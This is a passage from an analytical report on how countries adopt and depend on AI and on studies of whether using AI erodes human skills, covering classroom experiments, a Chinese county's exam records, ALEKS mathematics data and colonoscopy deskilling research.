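Countries rank differently on AI use. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, as CFR summarises it, estimates that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1 per cent in the first half. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest rates, while the United States ranked 24th. These figures are about a year old, and both the models and the number of users have changed a lot since.

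People in richer countries use AI more, but income clearly doesn't explain all of the difference, or the United States would rank much higher. The Emirates and Singapore have invested heavily in fast internet and in digital training for students and workers. That fits Ding's view that broad skills help a technology spread, though he was thinking more of engineers than of office workers using chatbots. With so few countries, it is also hard to separate the effect of training from the effects of good infrastructure and an enthusiastic government.

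A count of users doesn't measure how much they use AI or what for. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who directs a team of agents all day. The European Central Bank's survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025 is a better measure of how heavily firms use AI. About 71 per cent used it, but only 7 per cent used it significantly. Firms most often named a lack of AI skills as the main obstacle to using it more, so human capital still seems to limit adoption, at least in Europe.

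Counts of users also miss AI that runs machines. Zhou (2026) reports in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* that the American researchers behind the survey were impressed by Chinese AI in the physical world. This supports the Stimson Center's view that the United States is watching the wrong race. A port that runs its cranes with AI may add more to national power than thousands of casual users, but it would barely show up in a survey of people.

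The effect of all this use on output is even harder to measure. In March 2026 Jerome Powell, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said that the effects of generative AI had hardly begun to appear in American productivity. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from given labour and capital, by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. Anthropic estimated in late 2025 that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of labour productivity, which would compound to about 20 per cent over a decade. The two estimates measure different things, and both predate the current models, but they differ mostly because of their assumptions about how many tasks AI will help with and by how much.

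US employment data show limited evidence that AI is replacing people. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found that total employment had grown by about 2.5 per cent since late 2022, while employment in computer systems design and related services had fallen by 5 per cent. It found no meaningful relation between an occupation's exposure to AI and its wage growth. If replacement does become common, the effects may appear first in the United States, because American firms can dismiss people more easily than European ones. The same flexibility could let American output rise faster.

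### What a supplier could cut off

A country that uses a lot of AI may own very little of it. *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Ahmed and Chorev, 2026) describes AI as a stack of layers, each of which a country needs to turn AI into power. Most countries start with American software and cloud services, and those that host their own systems generally buy American-designed chips. The harm from losing access would depend on which layer was cut off.

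| What a country imports | What happens if the supplier stops |
|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | Users lose the model at once |
| Cloud computing | Users lose the computing, and perhaps the data they store there |
| AI chips | Installed chips keep working, but the country falls behind |
| A downloaded open-weight model | The model keeps working, but no successor arrives |

Losing access to new chips would harm a country more slowly than losing access to models, but the harm would still be serious. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, a country that has 3 per cent of it and can buy no more chips will have less than 1 per cent a year later. Losing access to a model would do the most harm in a country whose workers had also forgotten how to do the work without it.

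Depending on an AI supplier can be risky even when the supplier is not a hostile government. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that AI companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute over taxes or content regulation. Even the Pentagon disagreed with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, while Claude was supporting American military operations.

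The two leading countries, the United States and China, also depend on each other. China wants the advanced chips that Nvidia designs, and Nvidia relies heavily on China for critical minerals. Both governments increasingly use export controls to exploit such dependence. Ahmed and Chorev conclude that reliance on others will make it hard for either country to turn a lead in AI into dominance.

The best model that anyone can download is Chinese, so an American company that runs it on its own servers relies on a Chinese developer. It relies on that developer less than if it rented the model, because China can't switch off a file on an American server. The dangers are that the model might contain flaws its users can't find, and that Chinese developers might stop releasing new models.

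### What smaller states can do

Open-weight models are the cheapest way for a country to protect itself against losing access to foreign AI. Mozilla found in September 2026 that the best open-weight model scored three index points below the leading closed model, at 60 per cent of the price. A government can download a model, keep a copy and go on using it whatever happens to relations with the country that made it. But it needs hardware to run the model, and if it rents that hardware from an American cloud company, it depends on that company instead.

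A state can also train its own model. A public consortium in Switzerland did so on public supercomputers and released everything, including the training data and code. Training a model domestically keeps skills in the country and suits languages and uses that large companies neglect. It is much less likely to produce a model that can compete with the best American or Chinese ones, which cost far more to train.

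*AI Sovereignty* proposes measuring a country's independence as the computing power it controls divided by the total it uses. A country can score higher on this measure and still be less powerful. One that controls all of a very small supply would score 100 per cent, while one that controls half of a supply 50 times as large would score 50 per cent but control 25 times as much computing power. For most small states, insisting on complete independence would mean having less AI.

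Countries can also get hardware by hosting foreign companies' data centres. The Emirates are building a very large site in a venture that includes Microsoft and OpenAI. This gives the host some leverage, since the owners can't easily move the site, but the chips still come from abroad and the owners control the models. The site is also a potential target. *AI Sovereignty* notes that Iran has already attacked data centres with drones.

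A few countries have something the leading countries need. The Netherlands has ASML, and Taiwan packages nearly all the advanced chips. Such a country can threaten to withhold its own supplies, which makes others less willing to cut it off.

Countries without such an industry could pool their money and buying power, or use several suppliers so that no single one can do too much damage. Ahmed and Chorev favour managing dependence over trying to escape it, and expect the gap between middle powers and great powers to grow. They may be too pessimistic about living standards, because a small country can get rich by using other people's technology well, as Singapore has. They are more convincing about power, because a state whose most capable workers are AI systems rented from a rival has to consider, in any serious dispute, whether the rival will cut off access.

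## Experiments on whether using AI weakens human skills

Researchers have begun to measure how practising with AI affects what people can do without it, and their results conflict. In several experiments, people who had used AI did worse than others once it was taken away. But in the largest experiment, which followed university classes for whole terms, students with AI did better.

### How the experiments work

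In most of the experiments, researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then take the AI away and give everyone the same test. People who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, for instance by being weaker at the task. Random assignment should make the two groups alike on average in every way except their use of AI, so a large difference in their test scores probably comes from the AI.

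The tests vary, so researchers often express results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that people who practise with AI can do worse than a group that practised unaided without having lost any skill. Suppose everyone can solve 50 problems out of 100 at the start, and after practice the unaided group can solve 70 and the AI group 60. The AI users learned less than they would have without it, but they still improved. To show that they had lost a skill, researchers would have to find them below their own starting level.

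Trattner also recommends using new problems and delaying the test, since an immediate test may pick up effects that soon wear off. Few experiments do all of this, and most provide evidence about whether people fail to learn a skill, not whether they lose one they already had.

### People who did worse without AI

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an early and much-cited experiment that divided nearly 1,000 students at a large Turkish high school into three groups. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The control group had only textbooks and class notes. The second group had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in a form much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a GPT-4 tutor that gave teacher-designed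 hints instead of solutions.

Students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than the control group in practice, but 17 per cent lower on a later exam without AI. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". Students who used the tutor largely avoided this harm.

The AI tutor doesn't seem to have taught students anything extra. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts the harm from the ordinary chatbot at 0.19 standard deviations. In a revised version from October, the tutor's estimated advantage over the chatbot is 0.18. The two figures nearly cancel out, so students with the tutor did about as well on the exam as students with no AI.

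Adults can perform worse without AI after much less use of it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes, with 1,222 Americans in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems. The AI group solved 57 per cent of these and skipped 20 per cent, while the control group solved 74 per cent and skipped 11 per cent.

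That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the practice problems, but people with AI could do that by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, which probably left more weak participants in the AI group. For the second experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 667 people and based the exclusions on a pretest taken without AI instead. The AI group then solved 71 per cent of the test problems and the control group 77 per cent, so the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping, 10 per cent against 7, was small enough to be due to chance.

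The third experiment gave 201 people reading comprehension questions. When working without AI, those who had previously used it answered 76 per cent correctly and skipped 8 per cent, while the control group answered 89 per cent correctly and skipped 1 per cent.

Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. In the second experiment, the AI group solved about 79 per cent of the problems they attempted, and the control group about 83 per cent. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so unaided work feels harder. They also think people who never struggle with problems don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiments didn't test either. Adults are unlikely to forget fractions in 15 minutes, so the gap probably reflects less practice and less effort. Participants received the same pay whatever they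 answered, so they had little reason to keep trying.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a situation closer to ordinary work. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

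Developers who had used AI averaged about 50 per cent on the quiz and the others about 67 per cent, according to *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of such studies. This gap is 17 percentage points, whereas the 17 per cent in Turkey is a proportion of the control group's grade. Measured that way, the developers with AI scored about a quarter lower. The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 52 people. The gap is 0.74 standard deviations, with a rough 95 per cent range of 0.2 to 1.3.

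The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. AI didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time. Today's AI agents need much less back-and-forth, so they would probably save more time. Shen and Tamkin expect people would also learn less from working with them.

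In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens. In any online experiment that only asks one group not to use AI, both groups may end up using it.

The loss can last at least two days. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 29 people who did a programming task with AI scored 89 per cent on it, against 69 per cent for 26 people without AI. On a quiz about the material straight afterwards, the AI group scored 41 per cent and the others 53 per cent. Two days later the scores were 39 and 52 per cent. The AI group learned less to begin with but didn't forget faster.

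Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had 124 people solve puzzles by using logical clues to put six objects in order. Each solved puzzle earned a point. During 20 minutes of practice, one group could get hints from a simulated AI for 0.1 points each, another could get them for 0.18 points each, and a control group had no AI. Each hint revealed the correct position of one object.

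The randomised comparison provides only weak evidence of harm. On the final test without AI, all three groups were equally accurate. People who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the control group. Every group got faster over the experiment. The control group improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute and the cheap-hint group by 1.32, but a difference that large would occur about one time in ten even if hints had no effect. Of the 82 people who could buy hints, 33 never did, which may have hidden some harm.

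Wu and colleagues also found that people who spent more of the practice time thinking for themselves improved more. An extra minute of independent work was associated with 1.5 per cent higher accuracy and 2.5 per cent faster answers on the final test. This part of the study was not randomised, because people chose how long to try before buying a hint, and determined people may both try longer and learn more. After adjusting for initial ability, the researchers found no relation between the number of hints people bought and how much they learned.

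### People who did as well or better

Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students in one group could use any AI tool, and about 70 per cent of them used one, almost always ChatGPT. Everyone then took a test, and about a week later took another test and wrote another essay, all without AI.

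In the July 2026 version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes reported that access to AI raised test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, both on the day and a week later. In their October revision, the gain was 0.28 on the day and 0.21 a week later, with the later gain just short of statistical significance. The essays students wrote without AI a week later were also somewhat better, though this could also be due to chance.

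The gain on the first test may be partly due to cheating. Students with AI access broke the rules more often, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so that result is more convincing in that respect. The July version also reports almost no gain among students with the lowest grades and entrance exam scores, which suggests that AI could widen gaps between students.

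The largest experiment lasted much longer. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The tools included extra practice problems, role-playing exercises, and tutors that asked questions instead of giving answers. The researchers randomly chose which classes would start using the tools immediately and which would wait a term.

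Classes with the tools scored 0.32 standard deviations higher on exams taken without AI, usually on paper and under supervision, which would lift an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The 95 per cent range, 0.06 to 0.59, is wide for a study with thousands of students because Li and colleagues randomised whole classes, and there were only a few dozen.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the effort instructors put into using it. Instructors thought about where their students struggled, got technical support from the research team, and adjusted their tools during the term. Similar attention without AI might also have helped. Students in the waiting classes could presumably still use ordinary chatbots at home, so the experiment compares well-designed AI with whatever students were already doing, which may have included using AI.

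Other experiments found neither lasting benefit nor harm. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people did better at a board game with AI help but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. They still rated their unaided play more highly than the control group rated theirs. This overconfidence could make people slow to notice what they haven't learned.

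*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm when participants answered follow-up questions without AI, and a modest gain among those with less education. The questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so the results don't show that they could solve a new one.

The table lists the main results reported in standard deviations. It leaves out Liu's first experiment because of the problem with exclusions.

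| Experiment | Time with AI | Effect on unaided scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Four 90-minute sessions | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor with hints | Four 90-minute sessions | About 0 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with a pretest | Under 15 minutes | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Under 15 minutes | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Up to 35 minutes | −0.74 |
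| Contractor and Reyes, same day | Up to 35 minutes | +0.28 |
| Contractor and Reyes, a week later | Up to 35 minutes | +0.21 |
| Li and colleagues | One term | +0.32 |

Experiments with longer use didn't find worse effects, but the experiments differ in too many other ways for this to be very reassuring. Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. Many of those experiments tested AI systems that researchers had adapted for teaching, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when people use an ordinary chatbot as they please.

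### Answers and explanations

The most popular explanation for the conflicting results is that AI harms learning when it gives people answers and helps when it explains things. In Liu's second experiment, 61 per cent of people with AI said they had mainly asked for answers, and this group solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group.

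Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern when they watched recordings of their developers. They sorted 24 people with AI into six groups.

| How developers used AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let AI take over | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had AI find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |
| Had AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% |
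| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33 per cent, and the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69 per cent, slightly more than developers without AI. So people could use AI and learn just as much, but only half of these 24 did.

However, people chose how to use the AI, so these comparisons could reflect differences between the people. In Liu's figures, the 12 per cent of people who had AI but said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent of the test problems, while the control group solved 77 per cent. Both had practised without AI's help, so something else, perhaps motivation, must explain the difference. It could also explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

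Sorting people by how they use AI is also difficult. In the July version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes had an AI model read students' conversations, and it classified 32 per cent of AI users as having AI do the work for them. For the October version, a research assistant read the conversations and put only 9 per cent, or about seven people, in that category. On average, those students had lost their advantage a week later, but the group is too small to show much.

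Experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same AI provide better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six of them, including the Turkish one. In four, steering people away from having AI do the work raised their later scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In the other two, it made no clear difference. One of these gave students written advice, which made them paste fewer questions into the AI but didn't raise their exam scores.

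AI tutoring can also be more effective than good classroom teaching. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites a university physics course in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class. It also cites a survey in which 54 per cent of American science and engineering students said they used AI to support their own reasoning and 46 per cent said they used it as a shortcut to answers. Self-reports like these probably understate the use of shortcuts. At Middlebury, 17 per cent of students with AI access said they had used it to draft text, but their conversations with it showed that 29 per cent had.

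### What AI replaces, and when the test comes

AI may also do more harm when it takes over the skill that the test measures. In Turkey, the chatbot solved mathematics problems for students who would later have to solve such problems themselves. At Middlebury, AI did some of the writing, but the test covered facts and concepts. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information, which may be a better way to learn facts.

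The university experiment also fits this explanation, because AI in its courses mostly added practice instead of replacing it. Scores rose even though the exams tested problem-solving. The AI often gave students more problems to practise on, and most instructors had students attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before they could see an answer.

The effect of AI on skills may also depend on how skilled the person already is. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers can see why the AI's draft is better than their own, while junior lawyers may learn little from a draft they couldn't have written. If this is common, AI could make today's experts better while making it harder to train new ones.

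The timing of the test explains less. Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of taking the AI away, so annoyance at losing it might account for some of the harm. Annoyance can't explain the programming quiz result, where the gap was as large after two days. The gain at Middlebury shrank slightly over a week, but the drop could easily be chance.

Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35 minutes, and nearly everyone used most of it. Outside the laboratory, a student with AI might finish in ten minutes and stop working. AI could then increase how much people learn per minute while reducing how much they learn in total. They acknowledge this possibility and don't expect widespread use of AI to raise learning overall.

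### What short experiments can't measure

Most of these experiments gave people AI for less than an hour, so we can't estimate the effect of years of use by scaling up their results. Harm might build up if people get used to giving up early, or it might fade as they learn when to ask for an explanation. Even Li and colleagues observed few classes in a second or third term, so they can't say whether the gains last when instructors teach the course again.

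Longer studies are hard to run. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial in British schools in which human tutors supervised an AI tutor and approved most of its messages unedited. Students could get different kinds of help in different sessions, so the trial couldn't isolate the long-term effect of any one kind. The paper recommends giving each student the same kind of support for several months and then testing them with an outside exam.

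Low stakes are also a problem. A developer paid $150 regardless of their quiz score has less reason to understand the code than one who will have to fix it later. This could exaggerate the harm from AI, since people with more at stake might use it more carefully. But tight deadlines at work could also push people to accept AI's answers without trying to understand them.

The AI has changed too. The Turkish students used a model from 2023, and the Middlebury students and the developers used models from 2024. Better models make fewer mistakes and can explain more clearly, which should make them better tutors. But people can also hand more of their work to them. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

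Above all, an unaided test measures only part of what makes a person productive. Suppose AI makes someone's output 48 per cent higher when they have it and 17 per cent lower when they don't, borrowing the Turkish figures purely as an illustration. If AI is unavailable for a share p of their working time, they produce more than someone who never uses it as long as

1.48 × (1 − p) + 0.83 × p > 1

which holds whenever p is below about 74 per cent. On these numbers, a worker who almost always has AI would be foolish to give it up to protect their unaided skill. The unaided score matters much more in an emergency, or if a foreign supplier might cut off access.

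The calculation assumes that people can use AI equally well regardless of their skill. That may be wrong, because someone has to notice when the AI makes a mistake. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with this in mind, and the skill that suffered most was finding errors. To measure the whole effect, researchers would have to give some new employees full access to AI and others limited access for several years, then compare how well both groups work with and without AI, including how many of its mistakes they catch. The AI being studied would be several generations out of date by the time the results came in.

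## Skill loss in schools and clinics, and what it could mean for a nation

AI has already spread through schools and clinics that keep detailed records, so researchers can look for skill loss over months or years without running an experiment. But nobody assigns AI at random, and other things may change while it spreads, so every result has other possible explanations.

### Homework and exams in a Chinese county

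The most detailed records come from a county in central China with more than a million people. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students there, aged roughly 12 to 18, over 30 months. Their schools set homework on a digital platform that records each score and the time between opening an assignment and handing it in. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used generative AI, and about 80 per cent had used it by then.

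To estimate the effect, Strömberg and colleagues measured how scores changed among students who started using AI in the same month, compared with the month before. They then subtracted the change over the same period among students who never used AI. The difference is the effect of AI if both groups' scores would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and their exam scores did move together until the first group started using it.

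Six months after starting, AI users scored 18 per cent higher on homework and took 45 minutes over an assignment instead of 64, but they scored 20 per cent lower on monthly closed-book exams. On the entrance exams for high school and college, AI users scored about 7 per cent lower on average. Those who had used AI for at least two years scored 24 per cent lower on the high-school exam and 18 per cent lower on the college exam. These larger figures deserve less weight, because few students had started that early and students take each entrance exam too rarely to check for earlier trends in their scores.

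Most users seem to have let AI do their homework. Among those who had used it for more than five months, 81 per cent finished in under 50 minutes, faster than almost anyone without it. Their homework was excellent, but their exam results were poor. AI users who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. *The 50 percent problem*, an essay on the study, claims that about half of all students had stopped doing their homework independently. That figure applies only to students who had used AI for more than five months, so the share of all students was at most about 40 per cent.

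The estimated loss is 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 8th percentile. Part of this comes from averaging several subjects, which narrows the spread of scores, but the loss in mathematics alone was still 0.84 standard deviations. Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20 per cent loss is close to the 17 per cent that Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey. In standard deviations, though, the Turkish loss was only 0.19, less than a quarter of the Chinese loss in mathematics. The Chinese loss is also large relative to the time AI saved, which was less than three hours out of more than 40 hours of study a week. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that homework is unusually effective practice, and that students who outsource it probably outsource other schoolwork too.

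Something else might have both pushed students towards AI and lowered their marks. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes, who manages the bank's Human Capital Project, gives the example of parents who leave home to find work. Their children's results often drop sharply, and the children might turn to AI because nobody is there to help. Strömberg and colleagues reply that only five students who weren't using AI saw their marks fall by more than 20 per cent within six months. This is a good reply, because family troubles were common before AI and almost never had such a large effect.

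Teachers might also have changed their exams as more students used AI, but scores fell by about as much on county-wide exams, which all students in a grade take. Scores fell by 5 per cent among students who reported using AI for less than an hour a week, and by 30 per cent among those who reported using it for five hours or more. AI probably caused a substantial loss, but I am less confident about its size, since education researchers rarely see effects this large and nobody has yet repeated the study elsewhere.

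The loss for each student who uses AI may also be shrinking. Students who had been using AI for five months scored about 25 per cent lower in early 2023 and 16 per cent lower in June 2025, perhaps because students or teachers had adapted. But AI's estimated effect on the county's average exam score grew from 3.4 per cent in the first two school years to 9.9 per cent by June 2025, because many more students were using it.

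### Word problems and graphs in American mathematics

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) had no record of who used AI, so in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* they compared two kinds of problem on ALEKS, an American online mathematics platform. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer. A graphing problem is harder to give to a chatbot because the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

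In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, the time students spent practising word problems fell relative to graphing problems, by 31 per cent in high school, 27 per cent in college and 9 per cent in middle school. There was no clear change among ten-year-olds. On college placement tests, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

Rismanchian and colleagues used 6,698 answers from supervised placement tests to see whether students had learned less. The odds of a correct answer on a word problem fell by 25 per cent relative to graphing problems (95 per cent interval, 2 to 44 per cent). FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports this as a fall from about 80 per cent correct to about 60 per cent, which is too large. At 80 per cent correct, the odds are four to one, and cutting them by a quarter gives three to one, or 75 per cent correct. The 60 per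 cent figure probably comes from yearly averages that don't adjust for differences between questions.

On unsupervised tests the odds of a correct answer rose by 85 per cent. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could explain opposite results on the two kinds of test. But a decline in students' reading could have lowered their scores on word problems and not on graphs, while cheating with AI raised their unsupervised scores. The drop in practice time still makes AI the more natural explanation for both results. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns ALEKS. The researchers acknowledge that the students whose practice they timed were not those who took the placement tests.

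### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The school studies are about skills that students failed to acquire, while evidence that experts lose skills they already had comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres installed AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The AI switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

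In the three months before they began using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before, so any loss of skill was probably in detecting smaller growths.

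The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, which makes adenomas less likely, and more of them were men, which makes adenomas more likely. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences probably remain. She also notes that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that seasonal variation or a longer trend might explain the decline.

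The detection rate with AI also supports these doubts. When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. That is below the rate before AI was introduced, though the difference could be due to chance. If doctors had lost only their unaided skill and AI was making up for it, the rate with AI should have held steady or risen. Fewer adenomas among the later patients would explain a fall both with and without AI.

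A later study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so the rows below can be compared only by the changes within them.

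| Patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of when each team looked. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A doctor who is used to AI might relax when it is off but recover once it is permanently removed. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the small growths that the Polish doctors seem to have missed.

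Other evidence from colonoscopy is mildly reassuring. *Reply to Henry and East* defends a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection didn't decline, but urges caution. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later got better results, but the study included only six doctors.

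### From weaker people to a weaker country

In Just Security's *AI’s Hidden National Security Cost*, a former American deputy assistant secretary of defence argues that generative AI may erode the critical thinking on which national security depends. She describes days of up to thirteen meetings, when she could read the papers only while walking from one to the next and had to rely on what she already knew. Officials who had let AI do their thinking since school might make worse decisions in the same situation. The essay cites studies of individual skill, including the Polish one, but no evidence that any country has become less secure.

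Skill loss in schools and clinics would shift relative national power only if four conditions hold. The losses must last and affect much of the population. Unaided skill must still matter. Countries must differ in how much skill they lose, and the loss must outweigh what AI adds.

**The losses last and are widespread.** There is better evidence that the losses are widespread than that they last. In the Chinese county, most students used AI and most regular users lost a lot. But they hadn't stopped using it before the exams, so nobody knows how quickly they would catch up if they did. Catching up might be hard, since new material builds on old. The best evidence of lasting loss in adults involves older software. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than ten years and, when it was taken away, had forgotten how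 to do several routine tasks.

Even a lasting loss among students would take a long time to weaken a workforce. Suppose people work for 45 years and every new worker is 10 per cent less productive than those before them, roughly in line with the fall in the county's average exam score. After ten years, new workers would make up 22 per cent of the workforce, and average productivity would be 2.2 per cent lower. The full 10 per cent drop would take 45 years. The loss would come sooner if today's workers also forgot what they know, but the Norwegian results give some reason to doubt that they would.

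**Unaided skill still matters, though not for every task.** Few people can still do long division quickly, and no country is weaker for it, because calculators are cheap, almost never wrong and don't depend on a supplier. They also leave people to decide what to calculate. Rismanchian and colleagues think this is why calculators did less harm than chatbots, which can take over the reasoning as well, though they didn't test the comparison themselves.

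Autopilots are a more worrying precedent. They fly well in ordinary conditions and hand control back when something goes wrong, which is when a pilot most needs skill. Trattner cites research showing that pilots in automated cockpits lose skills they rarely practise, especially mental ones such as navigation and recalling procedures. Airlines counter this by making pilots practise in simulators, but most professions that use AI have no equivalent.

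How much unaided skill is worth to a country depends on what the country needs it for:

- *Outages.* A short failure costs little compared with the gains from AI the rest of the time. A long one could be very costly, but none of these studies measured how badly a dependent workforce would cope.
- *Cut-off access.* Countries that rent AI from abroad are exposed to this, and a rival would probably choose the moment when it hurt most.
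- *Checking AI's work.* The evidence is stronger here, since the developers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment lost most on questions about finding errors.
- *Resisting manipulation.* Trattner describes a four-week study in which people judged claims more accurately with AI's help, but became less accurate on new claims immediately afterwards. The study had no comparison group without AI.
- *Original research.* The top third of students in the Chinese county lost 24 per cent and the bottom third 16 per cent, which is worrying if future scientists come from the top third. But school exams are a poor measure of originality, and AI now does a growing share of research itself.

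**Countries differ in how much they lose.** This premise has the least evidence. An equal loss everywhere would do little to change relative power. Nobody has measured the loss in the same way in two countries. The Chinese and American results can't be ranked, because one compares users with non-users and the other compares two kinds of problem.

Countries are still likely to differ in how much skill they lose. In the Chinese county, younger students lost 24 per cent and older ones 17 per cent, and teachers told Strömberg and colleagues that older students do more of their work under supervision. A country where students do most of their practice in class might therefore lose less than one that relies on homework, even if students in both used AI equally often. Figures on how many people use AI would not show this difference.

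**The loss outweighs what AI adds.** Colonoscopy is one of the few fields where both the loss and the gain have been measured. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials, in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. If AI raises detection by those 8 points when it is on and lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, as the Polish figures suggest, a hospital gains if it uses AI in more than 43 per cent of examinations. But at the Polish centres doctors found adenomas less often than before even with AI on, and at Zhou's own hospital AI made no significant difference, so the hospital stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues also say some trials may have overstated AI's benefit because the doctors working without it had already got used to it.

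How much skill loss matters to a whole economy depends mostly on how much AI raises productivity. A 2.2 per cent loss over ten years would be more than three times Acemoglu's estimate of AI's total gain, but only about a ninth of the gain Anthropic's estimate implies. Under the most optimistic forecasts, the loss looks trivial as long as AI keeps running. If AI adds very little to productivity, people may not use it enough to lose much skill.

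### Limiting AI in schools while a rival does not

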